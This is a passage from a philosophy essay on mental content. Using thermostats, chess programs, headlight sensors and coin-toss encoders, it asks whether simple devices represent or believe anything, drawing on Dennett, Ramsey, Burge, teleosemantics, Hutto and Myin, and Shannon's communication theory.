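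The record of the board is much more like a belief, but other parts of the machine may not have full access to each other's results. In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett mentions Marvin Minsky's complaint that the main routines of 1970s chess programs didn't have enough access of the right kind to the routines that evaluated lines of play. A state that only one routine can use is closer to Stich's subdoxastic states than to a belief. Millikan also observes that a machine's skill at chess gives us no reason to expect it to avoid harmful magnetic fields.

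Jonathan Bennett proposed another test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. If no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all and only these cases, then saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some captures a unity we would otherwise miss. The thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains every case in which it turns on the heat. Dennett replied that one theorist's unifying concept may seem to another like an inflated name for a collection of separate reflexes.

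He could also object to the last column of the table. On his theory, to believe something is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief, whatever is going on inside. So if "it thinks it should get its queen out early" improves our predictions, perhaps the machine does think so. But we would expect a person with that belief to recommend early queen moves to a beginner, to be surprised when a grandmaster avoided them, and perhaps to have second thoughts after losing fifty games. If the machine does none of these things, ascribing the belief to it predicts little except the early queen moves that led us to ascribe it.

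### Is "representation" already too much?

Some philosophers think that thermostats don't even have representations. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that a state is a representation only if representing something is part of how it does its job. In his view, many states that scientists call representations are merely relays, which respond reliably to one thing and cause another. A thermostat's metal strip bends in the cold and closes a switch. We can explain this completely by citing the strip's physical properties, as we can with a rifle's firing pin. Ramsey was more willing to count maps and models as representations, which a system can use in place of the things they stand for.

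Shea's usual answer is that content explains why a system succeeds. He argues that because his theory relies on causal explanation, it makes content no more dependent on our interests than the properties in any other science. Frances Egan objects that too many causal relations could play this role, and that choosing between them reflects our interests. The thermostat shows that her worry is reasonable, because its success depends on the temperature at the sensor, the temperature of the room and the comfort of the people in it. The recipe favours the room, but an engineer testing the sensor might prefer to talk about the sensor's own temperature.

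I think Ramsey's challenge is hard to meet fully for the thermostat. Content helps us distinguish a false reading from a stuck valve, but "the sensor was warmer than the room" would do nearly as well. The challenge is easier to meet for the chess machine, because its record of the board stands in for the real board while it evaluates moves that nobody has made.

Tyler Burge holds that representation begins with perception. He distinguishes perception from *sensory registration*, in which a state reliably responds to some condition and has the function of doing so. For Burge, a perceptual system must also pick out the same feature of the world despite changes in how it affects the senses. We see a white wall as white in both sunlight and shade. A thermostat next to a lamp can't separate the lamp's heat from the warmth of the room, so it only registers temperature. Burge also distinguishes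 doing something useful from being accurate.

Teleosemantics can agree with that last point, since a smoke alarm that is working properly can still give a false alarm. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, repeat Millikan's complaint that Burge doesn't say clearly what accuracy requires beyond what her theory provides. They acknowledge that Peter Schulte thinks this complaint isn't entirely fair to Burge. Burge's distinction may still be a good one, since a thermostat that could correct for lamps and sunshine would represent the room's temperature in a more demanding way. But it could be a distinction between two kinds of state that both have content.

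### Can functions make anything true or false?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make the most general objection. They accept that selection can give a state the function of guiding an animal's responses to certain things, and that the state can fail to do this. They call this directedness "Ur-intentionality", but they deny that it gives the state a truth condition, because responding to flies in the right way is not the same as representing that a fly is there. They think real content depends on social practices.

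Mann and Pain distinguish two demands in this objection, one of which is that a state with content must be able to be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that a correlation doesn't become a truth condition just because something has the function of maintaining it. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't start with correlations. It holds that the design of a signal's producer and consumer determines what the signal is *supposed* to correspond to, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings can't be false because indicating age isn't their function.

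One example is a car whose headlights come on when a sensor detects that it is getting dark. If the sensor signals darkness at noon, the signal is false because it doesn't match the conditions in which headlights help the driver. The signal can also be true by accident. If a loose wire triggers it just as the car enters a tunnel, the headlights help the driver and the signal is true, although the sensor did not detect the darkness. A theory that counted every malfunction as a falsehood would get this case wrong.

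Mann and Pain also discuss an objection from John Haugeland, who imagines a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid a harmless kind with red and green stripes, since their eyes respond to it in the same way. Haugeland says that we can't call this a mistake, because every normal bird does it, and biological standards only let us say that an individual differs from what is normal for its species. Mann and Pain reply that he hasn't ruled out that the further standards he wants also come from functions. The recipe may offer a more direct answer. Avoiding a butterfly helps the bird only if the butterfly is poisonous, so if the bird's state means *poisonous*, the whole species makes the same mistake about the striped ones.

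The other demand is that a state with content must represent its object in a particular way. Mann and Pain illustrate this with Fred, who is only mildly interested when he reads that Mark Twain has died, but is upset when his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, has died. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so both beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances. If content is just a truth condition, Fred seems to have learned nothing from the grocer.

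Mann and Pain answer that Fred has two mental files (Millikan calls them "unicepts") for the same man. The newspaper's report goes into the file connected with *Huckleberry Finn*, and the grocer's goes into the file connected with Fred's neighbour. The two beliefs have the same content, but they affect Fred differently because they are linked to different beliefs. If this works, teleosemantics doesn't need to add anything to truth conditions. The problem hardly arises for a thermostat, because it has only one way of representing that its room is cold.

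Mann and Pain wonder whether the dispute about truth conditions is merely verbal. Both sides agree on how the frog's eye controls its tongue and that the eye can fail to perform its function, but they disagree about whether to call such a failure a false representation. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, also accuses Hutto and Myin of applying different standards to language and to simple minds. For thermostats and headlights, the dispute seems mostly verbal. Someone who reserves "representation" for something richer would need another word for a signal that doesn't match what it is supposed to match, but could then say nearly everything teleosemanticists say about simple devices.

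### Content in communication engineering

Engineers describe some simple signals as representations. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, gives the example of a device that sends the results of coin tosses. It encodes heads as 1 and tails as 0, so it sends heads, tails, heads as 101. A decoder at the other end turns 101 back into the original sequence. The encoder is the producer, the decoder is the consumer, and their shared function is to reproduce the results. The signal 101 therefore represents the sequence heads, tails, heads. If noise changes the signal to 100, it misrepresents the last toss.

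Mann argues that many philosophers have misread Claude Shannon, who founded communication theory in 1948. They say the theory has nothing to do with content, and often cite his remark that the meaning of messages is irrelevant to the engineering problem. On Mann's reading, Shannon was talking about the messages that people want to send. The engineer doesn't need to know whether a string of letters is a love poem or nonsense, but the signal has to stand for those letters, or the decoder couldn't recover them.

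The theory's results also depend on this relation. Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer sequences for rare letters such as Q. This saves time only because the dot stands for E. One of Shannon's theorems gives the smallest average number of symbols a code needs to describe a source's output. This limit would make no sense if the symbols didn't describe anything.

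Mann doesn't think the engineers' choice of words settles the philosophical question. He allows that we might reinterpret their talk of representation without appealing to content, and that many theories would exclude such simple signals, but he thinks philosophers should at least consider them before ruling them out. The signals are also a useful precedent for talking about machines, because an engineer can say exactly what 101 represents, and when it is wrong, without anyone supposing that the decoder believes the coin landed heads.

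### What a claim about content leaves open

McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". This is good advice even for someone who rejects his claim that thermostats have beliefs. If a thermostat represents the room as too cold, we know when its state is correct and which consumer uses it. Whether the thermostat also has beliefs depends on what else it can do with that state. To find out, we could block its usual response and see whether it uses the information in another way, as McCarthy's household did when the valve stuck.

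Intentions also need separate evidence. The thermostat's state directs the boiler to come on, but a state can have directive content without being part of anyone's plan. Predictable effects can also be unintended. Millikan's examples are that we flatten the carpets we walk on and kick doctors who tap us below the knee. A chess program could likewise move its queen out early without planning to.

The same is true of interests, where things can be good or bad for someone. When a thermostat gives a false reading, the people in the room get cold, but the thermostat is no worse off. A frog that snaps at lead loses a meal, which is bad for the frog, but we don't learn this from the content of X alone. Even philosophers who base an organism's interests on its biological functions would say that a tree has an interest in water, whether or not any of its states represents water.
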